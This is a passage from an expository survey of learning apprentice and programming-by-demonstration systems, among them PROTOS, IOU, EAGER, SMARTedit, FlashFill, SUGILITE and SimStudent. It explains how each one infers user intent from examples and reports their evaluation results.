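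To diagnose a patient, PROTOS first uses "remindings", learned associations between features and disorders, to list the likely diagnoses. It then compares the patient with the most typical stored case of a likely disorder. The two cases don't have to match exactly, because PROTOS can use the expert's earlier explanations to show that different features provide the same evidence. If the match is good, PROTOS presents the diagnosis to the expert.

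Its questions depend on what goes wrong:

| Failure | What PROTOS asks |
|---|---|
| It finds no diagnosis | What is the diagnosis, and how is each feature relevant to it? |
| Its diagnosis is wrong | Was the match sound? Do any unmatched features rule out this diagnosis? What else distinguishes the two cases? |
| Its diagnosis is right, but some features don't match | Are these features equivalent to features of the stored case? |

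Bareiss and colleagues demonstrated this by presenting the same patient early and late in training. The patient had a history of noise exposure, a mild hearing loss, and a notch in the hearing test at 4 kilohertz, but otherwise normal results. Early on, PROTOS suggested a normal ear because the patient had every feature of its stored example of a normal ear. The expert rejected this and told PROTOS that the three extra features were incompatible with that diagnosis. PROTOS had no other good match, so it asked for the correct diagnosis, which was noise damage to the inner ear. The expert explained how each feature was relevant, and PROTOS stored the patient as its first example of the disorder.

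After 175 other cases, PROTOS found the right diagnosis by itself. It had already learned that mild and moderate losses were sometimes interchangeable for this disorder, but two features still didn't match the stored case. One was a reflex that was normal in this patient and elevated in the other, a difference the expert said sometimes didn't matter for this diagnosis. The other was a notch that the expert had called by two different names. PROTOS learned both equivalences and did not store the new case, because it would have added nothing to the existing example.

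PROTOS stored a new case even when the expert couldn't explain a mismatch, so it could learn from cases from which LEAP would have learned nothing. However, such a case may help only with patients whose cases closely resemble it.

### How well PROTOS did

The training set had 200 cases, roughly the number an audiologist sees in graduate school. PROTOS kept 120 as examples. During training, it correctly diagnosed 82% of the cases that did not introduce a new disorder. Counting the 24 cases that did as failures lowers the figure to about 72%. PROTOS then diagnosed all 26 test cases correctly.

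PROTOS's score of 26 out of 26 is a good result, but the test was small. A program with a true accuracy of 89% would get the same score about one time in 20. The test also covered only 6 of the 24 disorders. PROTOS presented an average of 1.1 matches per test case to the expert, so it must have presented more than one in a few cases. It is unclear whether the first match in those cases was a wrong diagnosis.

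Reich (1991), in *Book Review*, questioned the use of a single subject area and asked why the largest category was missing from the test. *A Reply to Reich's Book Review of Exemplar-Based Knowledge Acquisition* (Bareiss, 1991) explains that the cases came from a clinic in the order patients arrived, and the most common disorder in training happened not to occur among the last 26. This order is more realistic than a hand-picked one, but it left PROTOS untested on that disorder. Bareiss also conceded that audiology had been chosen partly because it suited the method, so performance would probably be worse in less suitable subject areas.

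Explanation was the part of PROTOS its developers liked least. It supported only simple inferences, and they expected a large theory to become slow and hard to keep consistent. When the expert gave a new answer, PROTOS did not work out how the answer affected the rest of its knowledge. Some conflicts therefore appeared only when PROTOS later misdiagnosed a patient, and others were never found.

The same group was developing a program called KI to catch such conflicts immediately. In one example, a knowledge engineer adds that some plant seeds have no endosperm, the tissue that feeds the embryo. KI infers that these embryos will starve. When the engineer replies that they survive, KI's search for another source of food turns up photosynthesis, and the engineer confirms that some of the embryos use it. KI can then check whether they have chlorophyll and receive sunlight. KI could do this only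 because it had a botany knowledge base with about 4,000 entries, so the approach is of little use in the early stages of building a theory. Even with that knowledge base, the engineer had to choose which parts were relevant.

### Finding out by experiment

When an expert does not know the answer to a program's question, the program can sometimes find it by experiment. In the distillation example, Rajamoney and DeJong proposed testing the liquid in the second container or measuring the boiling points separately. Either experiment would rule out at least some of the three explanations. They also wanted to locate a false rule behind a contradiction by testing each link in the rival explanations.

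In *Learning by Experimentation*, Carbonell and Gil applied this idea to PRODIGY, a planning program. Its actions came with lists of conditions and effects, like those in DISCIPLE's complete theory, but the lists could be incomplete. When an action failed even though all its known conditions held, PRODIGY compared the situation with the last time the action had worked, because the missing condition had to be among the differences.

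Suppose PRODIGY is making a telescope mirror and fails to coat a clean piece of glass with aluminium. Eight facts about the situation differ from the last successful attempt. It restores four of them and tries again. If the coating now works, the cause is among those four; otherwise, it is among the other four. Each trial halves the list, so three trials identify the cause, as long as a single fact is responsible.

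An experiment that ruins glass does less harm than one that injures a patient. Carbonell and Gil allowed experiments only for failures that blocked a plan. The experiments also had to be safe and could not use up materials the rest of the plan needed. Many apprentices could not have met these conditions in ordinary work, because their users were treating patients or finishing designs.

An experiment can also test only facts about the world, not the expert's goals. It can show that alcohol collects in the second container, but the chemist might have wanted the water left behind.

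### Explaining one part and learning the rest

Some features of an example have no explanation. The function of a cup explains its flat bottom, but not why people call one vessel a cup and a larger one a mug. In *Induction Over the Unexplained*, Mooney (1993) presented IOU, a program that explains what it can and uses induction for the rest. IOU learned from labelled examples rather than by watching an expert, but it addressed the same problem of incomplete explanations.

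IOU starts with a theory that is too general. In Mooney's example, the theory defines a drinking vessel and can't tell cups from mugs or shot glasses. The program receives two cups as positive examples, and a shot glass, a mug and a can as negative ones. It proceeds as follows:

1. It finds all the features that the theory uses. These include a flat bottom, a handle, light weight and insulation.
2. It discards the can, which the theory already excludes because it has no handle and doesn't insulate. It would be too hot to hold.
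3. It removes the explained features from the other four examples, which leaves only colour, volume and shape.
4. It passes these to ID3, the inductive program that also served as a comparison for TSB. Both cups have a small volume, the shot glass is tiny and the mug is large, so ID3 concludes that the volume must be small.
5. It combines the results. A cup is a drinking vessel with a small volume.

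When ID3 ran on the original five examples without the theory, it produced the rule that a cup is either red, or white with a handle. This rule fits all five examples but is wrong. The theory helps by leaving fewer features that could fit the examples by coincidence. For rules that only list required features, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of unexplained features. The theory leaves 3 of the 11 features unexplained, so IOU should need about a quarter as many examples as ID3 alone.

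In a larger test with artificial objects, IOU started 25 percentage points ahead, but its lead narrowed to 5 after 30 examples. One definition ID3 learned from 30 examples was 92% accurate but left out handles, weight and insulation. It might have failed badly on a different mix of objects.

Mooney also tested IOU on soybean diseases and on hearing disorders, using the 226 patients from the PROTOS project. No suitable expert theories existed, so Mooney made some by running ID3 on all the data and deleting a fifth of the features from the resulting rules. The damaged theories correctly classified 50% of the soybean cases and 39% of the patients. Starting from these, IOU did as well with 100 soybean examples as a version of ID3 did with 200.

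Building the theories partly from the test cases favoured IOU. When Mooney built them from separate cases, IOU still learned faster at first, but its lead was no longer statistically significant after 95 soybean examples or 110 patients. This was partly because the new theories wrongly excluded some cases (16% of the patients), which IOU could not correct, since it can only add conditions, not remove them.

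IOU also assumes that the explained and unexplained parts of a definition involve different features. IOU's advantage on the hearing data mostly disappeared when Mooney's theories violated this assumption. An expert's habits may violate it too. For example, a designer's preference for NOR gates could depend on the form of the function, which LEAP's proof of correctness already uses.

Psychological experiments by Ahn and Brewer partly inspired the method. People read about the potlatch, a ceremony of Native American peoples of the Pacific Northwest. Given some background on the host's goals, they needed only one account to learn the parts that served to raise the host's status, but several to learn the purely ritual parts. An apprentice could similarly propose the explained part of a rule after one example and wait for more examples before accepting the rest.

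### Language models as a source of missing reasons

A language model could fill many of the gaps that stopped these programs, since it can suggest a plausible reason for almost any action, but that reason may not be the expert's. In the robot experiments by Hwang and colleagues, the language model's suggestions did not include the intended instruction in nearly a quarter of cases. When it was one of several suggestions, a program would still have had to pick it out.

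A language model could also make failures harder to notice. ODYSSEUS looked for missing knowledge only when it could not explain an action. A model that always offers an explanation would never trigger that search, and its wrong explanations would remain. Treating each suggestion as a conjecture would be safer. The program could check a suggested medical fact against patient records, as ODYSSEUS did, but it would still have to ask the physician whether that fact was the reason for the question.

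## How programming by demonstration handles ambiguous user intent

A program can misinterpret a recorded action even when the task takes no expertise. Programming by demonstration lets people create a program without knowing how to code. They perform a task on a few examples, and the computer generalizes from them. This suits office chores such as numbering a list or reformatting names. These systems usually have no domain theory to explain why the user did something, so they have to find the description the user meant among many possible descriptions of the action.

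### One recording, many descriptions

An ordinary macro recorder avoids the problem of ambiguous intent because it doesn't generalize. If someone types "1." in front of the first item on a shopping list, the macro types "1." in front of every item. To generalize, a program has to choose a general description of the text or object in each recorded step. Li, Labutov and colleagues (2018) call this the data description problem in *APPINITE*.

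For example, a user with a column of names types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". At least four descriptions fit, and they give different results for other names:

| Description | Ada Lovelace | Grace Hopper | Grace Brewster Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second word | Lovelace | Hopper | Brewster |
| Last word | Lovelace | Hopper | Hopper |
| Text after the first space | Lovelace | Hopper | Brewster Hopper |
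| Characters 5 to 12 | Lovelace | e Hopper | e Brewst |

If the user's second example is "Grace Hopper", three descriptions still fit. If it is "Grace Brewster Hopper", with "Hopper" as the answer, only "last word" fits.

But the user probably meant "surname", which isn't one of the four interpretations. "Last word" is usually a good substitute, but for "Martin Luther King Jr." the program writes "Jr." in the next column.

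### How EAGER showed its guess before acting

Cypher's *Eager* describes a program that ran in the background on Macintosh computers and watched for repetition. It worked mainly with HyperCard, an Apple application that stored information on stacks of cards.

In Cypher's example, a user makes a numbered list of message subjects. The user copies the first subject, types "1." and pastes the subject after it, then does the same for the second message. When the user opens the third message, EAGER's icon appears and the text it predicts the user will select turns green. EAGER treats selecting that text as confirmation, and revises its program if the user does something else. Once the predictions look reliable, the user can click the icon and EAGER finishes the list.

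EAGER finds repetitions by comparing each action with earlier ones of the same type and checking whether their objects form a pattern. It recognizes consecutive numbers and days of the week. It also recognizes uneven sequences such as 50, 72, 91, because people don't place objects on a screen exactly.

The message subjects pose the same problem as "Lovelace". The user copied words 2 to 3 of one line and words 2 to 5 of the next. HyperCard also reported that the lines had three and five words, so EAGER could infer that the selection ran from the second word to the last. Without the line lengths, EAGER might have inferred from 3 and 5 that the next selection should end at word 7.

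A highlighted word is easier to check than an abstract rule, and checking it takes no extra work because the user has to perform the next step anyway. In one study, seven people who knew nothing about EAGER each tried three tasks in HyperCard. They completed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and EAGER detected the pattern in all 17, even when people varied their method between repetitions. Six of the seven used the icon.

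Three of the seven users clicked on EAGER as soon as it appeared, without waiting to see whether its guesses were right. Yet all seven were uncomfortable giving up control once it took over. In response, Cypher made EAGER save a copy of any stack before changing it and added a mode that paused for confirmation before each action.

The highlighting also can't show when the program will stop. Cypher imagined a user who expects such a system to delete the documents in one folder but watches it delete every document on the disk. EAGER therefore stopped at the end of the first structure it was working through, such as a stack of cards.

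Some tasks have no pattern for a program to find, such as Cypher's example of deleting the names of people who are no longer friends. EAGER would not offer to help with this, which is safer than inventing a rule from the names.

### How SMARTedit kept every description that fit

EAGER showed one guess at a time. SMARTedit, a text editor built at the University of Washington, kept a version space of possible programs and could offer the next most likely guess when the first was wrong. *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003) treated the problem as learning a function from the changes caused by the user's actions. The function maps the editor's state before an action (the text, cursor position, clipboard and any selected text) to its state afterward.

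The version spaces in Mitchell's original method contained rules that classify an example as positive or negative. SMARTedit's contain functions with much more complicated outputs, so Lau and colleagues devised an algebra for building large spaces from small ones:

- An atomic space contains one simple kind of function, such as "go to row *C*" for any number *C*.
- A union combines alternatives. The space of row movements includes both "go to row *C*" and "move down *C* rows".
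- A join combines functions that work together. Joining a row movement with a column movement gives a location, and joining several actions in order gives a program.

If the cursor moves from row 5, column 1 to row 6, column 1, the row change fits both "go to row 6" and "move down one row", and the column fits both "go to column 1" and "stay in the same column". The join pairs each row option with each column option, so it contains four movements. If the user next moves from row 8, column 7 to row 9, column 1, only "move down one row and go to column 1" still fits.

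SMARTedit can store the row and column functions separately and combine them as needed. This saves little storage in a join of four movements, but the savings grow quickly. If a program has three actions with 100 candidate functions each, there are 100³ = 1,000,000 possible programs, but SMARTedit stores only 300 functions. The parts must be independent. Otherwise, the combined set would wrongly include some programs, such as those that paste text before cutting any.

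To make a prediction, SMARTedit runs the candidate functions on the current state and adds up the probabilities of those that agree. For an input *i*, the probability of an output *o* is

*P*(*o*) = Σ *P*(*f*), summed over every function *f* with *f*(*i*) = *o*

As a made-up example, the four descriptions of "Lovelace" might have probabilities of 0.35 for the second word, 0.30 for the last word, 0.25 for the text after the first space and 0.10 for the character positions. In "Grace Hopper", the first three all select "Hopper", which gets 0.90. In "Grace Brewster Hopper", each description selects different text, and the top prediction is "Brewster" with only 0.35. That prediction is wrong, but its low probability is a useful sign that it might be.

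In a published SMARTedit session, the user wanted to delete the comments from a web page's code, where each comment begins with `<!--`. The first comment followed the word "sample". After one demonstration, SMARTedit's top guess for the next step, at 36%, was to search for "ample" and move to the end of the word "example" further down. The correct guess, to search for `<!--`, came second at 26%. The researchers had assumed that people most often search for strings of about five characters, which favored "ample" over the four-character `<!--`. The user rejected the first guess and accepted the second, which eliminated "ample". At the third comment, the correct movement had a probability of 93%.

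SMARTedit ignored individual keystrokes and used only the result of each action, so a user could overshoot the target or correct a typing mistake without affecting what it learned. But this also discarded evidence about intent, since someone who uses the search command to reach a comment is probably looking for particular text. Lau and colleagues suggested using such clues to adjust the probabilities.

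It can also be unclear where one repetition ends and the next begins. Five recorded actions might be one repetition of a five-step task, or one repetition of a three-step task and part of another. In the main version of SMARTedit, the user pressed a button before and after each repetition. A second version required a button press only at the start of the recording and considered every possible repetition length, but it might need more examples.

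### How many examples SMARTedit needed

The researchers tested SMARTedit on 30 repetitive editing tasks, which a member of their team demonstrated. For each task, they counted how many repetitions it needed before it could do all the remaining ones correctly. Nine tasks took one repetition, nine took two, and most of the others took between three and six.

The slowest task took 19 repetitions because the first irregular case was the nineteenth. If it had come earlier, three repetitions would have been enough. As with the three-word name, one well-chosen example was more useful than many ordinary ones, but the user could not know in advance which example that was.

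Six computer science students tried seven tasks with and without SMARTedit's learning feature. With it, all six finished the first six tasks, except for two who failed the fifth. For these beginners, teaching SMARTedit saved time only if a task had more than about 15 repetitions. On one of the tasks, two of the researchers recovered the time spent teaching it after five repetitions.

Students who used SMARTedit complained mainly that they couldn't undo a wrong confirmation. If they accepted a bad guess and moved on, the system could discard the correct program, leaving no candidates and forcing them to start again. Its underlying mathematics treats every accepted guess as correct, though the user may have clicked too soon.

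Lau and colleagues pointed out that SMARTedit, unlike explanation-based learning, does not depend on a correct and complete domain theory. But its builders still have to decide which descriptions it can consider and how likely each one is.

### How FlashFill represents and ranks millions of programs

FlashFill, which Microsoft released as a feature of Excel 2013, has less information than SMARTedit because it doesn't record the intermediate steps. The user types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", and FlashFill infers how to fill the rest of the column.

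Gulwani (2011) developed the method in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* after studying online help forums, where people used examples to explain what they wanted. In one thread, a user needed to extract codes such as 865-000-0000 from long lines of text. An expert suggested taking the 12 characters after a bracket, but this failed on the next line. Counting characters from the first hyphen failed on another. Searching for groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens worked on the whole sheet.

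The expert could also have required every character to be a digit, or the code to start with 865, and the results on that sheet might have been the same. Gulwani concluded that a program only has to narrow the candidate descriptions until they all agree on the rows in the spreadsheet, without identifying the one the user has in mind. This is much easier, but the remaining candidates may disagree on rows the user adds later.

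FlashFill stores its candidates in a graph. "Lovelace" has eight letters, so its graph has nine points: one before each letter and one at the end. An arrow runs from each point to every later one, which makes 36 arrows. Each arrow stands for a piece of the output, such as "Love", and lists ways to produce it, by copying it from the input or inserting it as fixed text. Any path from the first point to the last produces the whole word, and there are 2⁷ = 128 such paths. The arrow that spans the whole word lists all four descriptions from the table, as well as the fixed text "Lovelace", which would put that name in every row.

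FlashFill also describes the start and end of each copied piece separately. With 10 ways to describe the start and 10 for the end, it stores 20 descriptions to represent 100 combinations. When the user gives a second example, FlashFill builds another graph and keeps only what the two graphs have in common. If they share nothing, it treats the examples as different cases and looks for a condition that distinguishes them, such as whether a date contains slashes or hyphens.

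A single example can fit a very large number of programs. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wanted to put "Mr." before each name in a list and typed "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". More than 10 million programs fit that example. Many of them take the "r" in "Mr." from the name. For instance, a program that copies the name's first letter in lower case would turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon".

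Because many programs can fit the same examples, FlashFill has to rank them. Gulwani's first version ranked simple programs higher, meaning those that had few pieces and located text by patterns rather than by counting characters. It also ranked programs that copied text from the input above those that inserted fixed text, which is usually right for surnames but wrong for the "r" in "Mr."

Singh and Gulwani replaced these hand-written preferences with a ranking learned from other tasks. Each training task came with several examples, and a program counted as correct if it fitted all of them and incorrect if it fitted only some. The learning algorithm then adjusted the weights of features, such as the length of a copied piece and how often its pattern occurred, so that at least one correct program would rank above all the incorrect ones.

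On 175 tasks from help forums and the Excel team, the new ranking reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. On one set of 123 test tasks, it got 91 right from a single example, while the old ranking got none. The averages may understate the difference, because each task came with only five examples and the old ranking still had not learned 72 of the tasks after four.

### What the ranking assumes about users

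A learned ranking puts first the program that people with similar-looking examples have usually wanted. In another of Singh and Gulwani's examples, a user types "M.Sipser" next to "Mark Sipser" and wants the first initial and surname of everyone on the list. The top-ranked program copies the "M" from the name, so "Louis Johnson" becomes "L.Johnson". But someone preparing French address labels might have meant "M." as the abbreviation for *Monsieur* and wanted "M.Johnson". Since both users would type the same example, a ranking that works better for most users would work worse for this one.

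A wider choice of descriptions makes the user's intent harder to infer. Gulwani noted that a more expressive language helps people with complicated tasks, but people with simple ones may have to give more examples because more descriptions fit the examples by accident.

FlashFill can also produce the right output for the wrong reason. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to count visits to the web pages in a "pictures" folder. The prototype filled in the column correctly, but its program identified those pages by the six slashes in their addresses rather than by the word "pictures". This worked because no other address on the list had six slashes. The program would have miscounted if someone had added a page at the same depth in another folder, such as /um/people/sumitg/pubs/2011/talk.html.

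The prototype had one safeguard against ambiguity. It ran all the remaining programs on every row and highlighted any cell where they disagreed. The user could click on the cell and choose another answer or type a new one. This works only if the correct program is among the candidates and gives a different result on some row of the current sheet. The counting program triggered no highlighting because its output was correct on every row.

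The prototype could also flag possible mistakes in the user's examples. One user typed "Kimberley, J." for someone whose name appeared as "Kimberly" in the input. No simple program fit both that example and the others, so the prototype set this one aside, learned from the rest and suggested "Kimberly, J." instead. The correction was sensible, but an unusual example might also be a deliberate exception, so the user should decide whether to accept the suggestion.

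### Asking for another example or offering a choice

Users can resolve many ambiguities by giving another example, but they first have to notice that something is wrong. A reviewer of FlashFill warned that "it can also lead to lots of bad data", since a few exceptions are easy to miss in a long column that is otherwise correct.

The program can help by choosing which row to ask about. If the four descriptions of "Lovelace" are equally likely, asking about "Grace Hopper" separates them into groups of three and one. In information theory, the expected value of the answer is

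−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits

The candidate descriptions give four different answers for "Grace Brewster Hopper", so asking the user for the correct one provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, enough to identify the intended description. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues showed in *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) that finding the most useful question is hard in general, and developed a faster, greedy method based on information theory.

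Choosing between two predictions is easier than inventing an example. Mayer, Soares and colleagues tested this idea in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015), using a program that extracts data from text files. In their illustration, a user wants a list of the authors in a bibliography. The program finds a place where its best candidates give different results and asks whether it should highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or neither. It then learns again, using the answer as a new example.

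The researchers compared asking users questions with a second method, which described the learned program in English and let users replace parts of it with alternatives. In a study with 29 people, both methods significantly reduced errors without slowing participants down. Participants slightly preferred answering questions, which surprised the researchers because earlier users had asked to see the programs.

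This preference may have arisen because the descriptions were hard to understand. The program for finding the authors ended its selection at the first full stop after a word in "CamelCase" (words joined together with capital letters). It gave the right result, but few people would recognize it as what they had meant. When Microsoft showed users of a related tool the program it had learned, one expert replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

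Questions about results avoid this problem, but they can't distinguish between reasons that would produce the same result on the current file. The method was also limited to 10 alternatives for each part of its best program. If the choices didn't include the correct answer, the user had to supply an example by hand.

### Asking users to say why

SUGILITE, a smartphone agent from Carnegie Mellon University, combined demonstrations with spoken instructions. Tom Mitchell helped develop both LEAP and SUGILITE, but only SUGILITE could ask users for their reasons.

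When a user selects an item on the screen and the description is unclear, SUGILITE asks the user to explain the choice aloud, according to *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration in GUI-Based Interactive Task Learning Agents* (2020). It translates the explanation into a query and shows on the screen what the query selects, so the user can correct it.

A user who taps the third hotel on a list may want the third result, the cheapest room or that particular hotel. If the user says "it's the cheapest one with parking", the agent can turn this into a search that will still work next week, when a different hotel is third. If the agent has missed the condition about parking, it may highlight another hotel, and the user can see that something is wrong. In the developers' study, this feedback helped people refine their descriptions to match what they meant.

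Like EAGER's green highlighting, the display is limited because it shows the result only for the current screen. If the cheapest hotel happens to have parking, the agent could drop the parking condition and still highlight the right hotel. The method also requires that the agent be able to find the user's reason in the app. If the user chose the hotel because a friend had recommended it, the agent has nothing to search for.

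Spoken instructions are ambiguous too. "Cheapest" could mean the lowest price per night or the lowest total with fees. SUGILITE used the instructions and the demonstration to clarify each other. Its successor PUMICE, the subject of *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (2019), also learned concepts and conditions this way. Conditions are hard to teach by demonstration alone. Someone who orders iced coffee on a hot day shows the agent how to order it, but not that the weather was the reason.

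Manshadi, Gildea and Allen (2013) had found a similar benefit in text editing. Their system found the correct program much more often and much faster when users described the task in words as well as giving examples. In the "Ada Lovelace" example, the words "get the last name" would favour "last word" over the other three descriptions straight away.

A spoken reason can replace several examples, especially when the program has no unusual case to show the user for clarification. Giving a reason takes more effort than accepting FlashFill's best guess, which requires only the first example. The guess is probably good enough for a short list that the user can check at a glance, but a reason is worth the effort when the user will run the program many times on data that nobody will check.

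### Screen-operating agents that ask follow-up questions

Newer agents use language and vision models to operate apps and websites. Recorded demonstrations are still important, but as training data from many people rather than lessons from the user. The user typically gives the agent a written request, which may leave out information the agent needs.

*Navi-plus* (2025) used recorded demonstrations to create practice in dealing with such requests. Its source material was two existing collections, AndroidControl for phone apps and Mind2Web for websites, in which trained people had carried out described tasks. The researchers processed each recording as follows:

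1. A vision-language model described the intention behind each action.
2. A language model decided which steps were "informative" and which were merely "transactional".
3. The language model rewrote the task description to leave out some of the informative steps.
4. For each of these steps, it wrote a question for the agent to ask and an answer for the user to give.

For example, if the original task was "book a table for four at seven o'clock", the shortened version might be just "book a table". The agent should then ask for the time and the number of people instead of guessing.

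This is a practical way to produce many ambiguous requests with known answers, since the recording contains the missing details. But it covers only one kind of ambiguity, in which a detail is absent and the user can supply it immediately. The example in which the user typed "Lovelace" was complete and still had four meanings, so an agent that looks only for missing details would have no reason to ask about it.

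The first step also brings back the data description problem. When a recording shows someone tapping the third hotel, the vision-language model has to describe the intention as choosing the third result, the cheapest room or a hotel by name. The person who made the recording could correct a wrong guess, but the simulated user's answers also come from a model.

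## How teachers build tutoring programs by demonstrating steps

A spreadsheet user can check FlashFill's output by looking down the column. A tutoring program is harder to check because it has to grade students on problems its teacher never solved.

An intelligent tutoring system presents a problem in an interface with a box for each step. It marks each step right or wrong and suggests the next one to a student who is stuck. Many of these systems use model tracing, in which the program uses if-then rules that can solve the problem to work out which steps are allowed next, then compares the student's step with those. Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2020), in *An Interaction Design for Machine Teaching to Develop AI Tutors*, report that programming such a tutor usually takes 200 to 300 hours per hour of instruction. In a simpler method, example-tracing, the tutor's author solves a problem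 in every acceptable way and the program grades students against the recording. This takes 50 to 100 hours, but the recording covers only one pattern of problem, and making more problems usually means writing spreadsheet formulas.

SimStudent, developed at Carnegie Mellon University from the mid-2000s, learns general rules from a teacher's demonstrations. Christopher MacLellan and colleagues followed it with the Apprentice Learner, a framework with interchangeable learning components. AI2T (pronounced "AI tutee"), described by Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2024) in *AI2T*, builds on both. With all three, the teacher can solve a few problems by hand, then correct the program as it tries new ones. This is close to the cycle LEAP's designers had in mind, except that the teacher's only task is to teach the program.

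### How, where and when

Suppose a teacher demonstrates 2/7 + 3/7 and writes 5 in the box for the numerator. To turn this into a rule, the program has to solve three problems, which Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, call how-learning, where-learning and when-learning:

| Problem | Correct answer for this step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How did the teacher compute the value? | Add the two inputs | Formulas that produce 5 |
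| Where did the inputs come from? | The numerators of the two fractions | Positions of the boxes in each example |
| When does the step apply? | When adding fractions with equal denominators | The teacher's approvals and rejections |

In how-learning, the program searches a library of functions for a formula that reproduces the teacher's value. An early SimStudent library for algebra had 24 functions, including ones that find a term's coefficient or reverse its sign. It also had 10 yes-or-no tests, such as whether an expression contains a constant. In *Domain General Tutor Authoring with Apprentice Learner Models*, MacLellan and Koedinger (2020) used only six functions and three types of relational knowledge for eight tutors in subjects ranging from language to engineering.

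The library is the domain theory, and a formula is the explanation of a step. The program generalizes the formula by replacing the 2 and the 3 with variables, and *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (2024) describes this as a form of explanation-based learning. But the explanation is much weaker than LEAP's proofs, because a formula only shows that someone could have got 5 this way. Nothing in the library defines a fraction, so the program can't prove that adding the numerators is correct.

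Where-learning starts with the particular boxes used in the first example and broadens their description when later examples use different boxes. In SimStudent, "the third cell in the first column" could become "any cell in the first column" and then "any cell in any column". This lets a rule for adding one column of digits also work on the next.

The formula doesn't help with when-learning, which finds the conditions for using it. A program that has seen only 2/7 + 3/7 might add the numerators of 1/2 and 1/3 and write 2, and as a tutor it would accept that answer from a student. Once the teacher rejects the step, the program looks for a condition that separates the correct case from the incorrect one. It can compare the number below the first input with the number below the second, so the condition doesn't depend on particular boxes. Weitekamp and colleagues found that the how and where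 parts usually stop changing after one or two examples, while the conditions take several more examples, both correct and incorrect.

The 2025 paper tested whether separating the three problems helps. The researchers compared, on a fraction tutor and an addition tutor, a program that learned everything at once with programs that split the job into two or three parts. Each split made learning more efficient by several orders of magnitude. Weitekamp and colleagues suggest this is partly because the program can identify which part of a rule caused a mistake.

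### An ambiguous fraction

The 5 in the example also equals 7 − 2. Both formulas use one operation and two inputs, so the program's usual preference for the simplest explanation can't decide between them. A second problem can. Suppose the teacher solves 1/7 + 3/7 and writes 4:

| Formula | 2/7 + 3/7 | 1/7 + 3/7 |
|---|---|---|
| First numerator + second numerator | 5 | 4 |
| Denominator − first numerator | 5 | 6 |
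| (Denominator + second numerator) ÷ first numerator | 5 | 10 |

Only the first formula fits both problems. If the second problem had been 1/5 + 3/5, the subtraction would also have given 4, and both short formulas would still have fit.

The number of candidate formulas grows quickly with their length. With four numbers on the screen and four arithmetic operations, there are 36 formulas with one operation. Those 36 results and the four original numbers make 40 values, and applying one more operation to any two of them gives up to 4,680 formulas. Most produce the wrong value, but Weitekamp and colleagues report that AI2T sometimes found thousands of explanations for one step.

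Matsuda, Cohen and colleagues (2006), in *Applying Machine Learning to Cognitive Modeling for Cognitive Tutors*, found such ambiguities in their tests of SimStudent. When the teacher simplified 3*x* = 9 to *x* = 3, the program could take the 3 in *x* = 3 to be the coefficient of 3*x*. It would then simplify 5*x* = 10 to *x* = 5. Another problem of the same form with different numbers was enough to correct this.

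Resolving some ambiguities takes a problem with a different structure. In all the training equations where SimStudent had to move a constant to the other side, the constant was the last term on the left. Even after eight problems, the program had learned to move the last term rather than the constant. That rule fails on 2 − 3*x* = 17, where the constant comes first.

The same report describes a test of the grain-size problem that LEAP's designers had predicted. When the teacher skipped intermediate steps, SimStudent learned several wrong formulas, which it corrected on later problems. Searching for a formula with three operations took about 40 seconds, and searching for a formula with four took about 40 minutes. When the teacher wrote out the intermediate steps, SimStudent found the right formula on the first demonstration for seven of nine rules.

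### Marking inputs and naming skills

A teacher can settle many ambiguities without solving another problem. In SimStudent, the teacher double-clicks the boxes used to work out a value before entering it. When adding 2/7 + 3/7, clicking the 2 and the 3 before entering 5 rules out 7 − 2 as the explanation. AI2T lets the teacher click the boxes after entering the value, and it updates its explanation with each click.

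Marking the inputs doesn't identify the formula when two formulas give the same result from those inputs. If the teacher clicks a 2 and another 2 and writes 4, the program can't distinguish addition from multiplication. AI2T users can resolve this by stating the formula in words or mathematical notation, or by picking it from a list of candidates.

SimStudent also prompted the teacher to name the skill behind each step, so that it could group demonstrations of the same skill. Suppose the teacher gets 4 from 2 and 2, and SimStudent infers addition. If the teacher later gets 9 from 3 and 3 under the same name, SimStudent can change its formula to multiplication, which fits both examples. Without names, the program would have to guess whether the second demonstration was a correction or a new skill.

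But the names can also mislead the program. In one SimStudent experiment, a single name covered both combining like terms, as in turning 3*x* + 2*x* into 5*x*, and copying the other side of the equation unchanged. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Matsuda, Cohen and Koedinger (2014) thought many teachers would miss this distinction, because experts are often unaware of how they divide up their work.

### Why the program should make mistakes

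That experiment compared two ways of teaching SimStudent to solve equations: only showing it correct solutions, or also letting it try steps itself and learn whether they were right. An existing commercial tutor served as the teacher. The researchers trained SimStudent on five sets of 20 problems and tested it on ten others. They scored each step by the share of SimStudent's applicable rules that were correct, so one correct rule and three incorrect ones would score 0.25.

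SimStudent averaged 0.80 with feedback and 0.62 from watching alone. The two versions were about equally likely to have a correct rule for a step, so feedback mainly helped SimStudent learn fewer wrong rules. This matters because a wrong rule makes a tutor accept a student's mistake.

When the teacher demonstrated one skill, the version that learned only from demonstrations assumed that the others did not apply and treated them as negative examples. But an equation often allows several good steps. About 26% of this version's negative examples were wrong, compared with 11% when the program got feedback.

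A step counted as correct here if the commercial tutor allowed it. Subtracting 2*x* from both sides of 2*x* + 3 = 5 is valid algebra, but it counted as an error because it brings the student no closer to the answer. Explaining how to compute a value can't teach the program to avoid such steps.

Matsuda and colleagues also timed a member of their team teaching SimStudent, which took 77 minutes with feedback and 238 minutes by demonstration alone. The time spent on each problem was almost the same, at 4.0 and 4.4 minutes. Most of the difference came from waiting for the program to learn from saved solutions, and from preparing and running separate tests, which the feedback method did not involve. These timings come from one person who helped develop the system, so they are a poor guide to how long a teacher would need.

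### When is the tutor complete?

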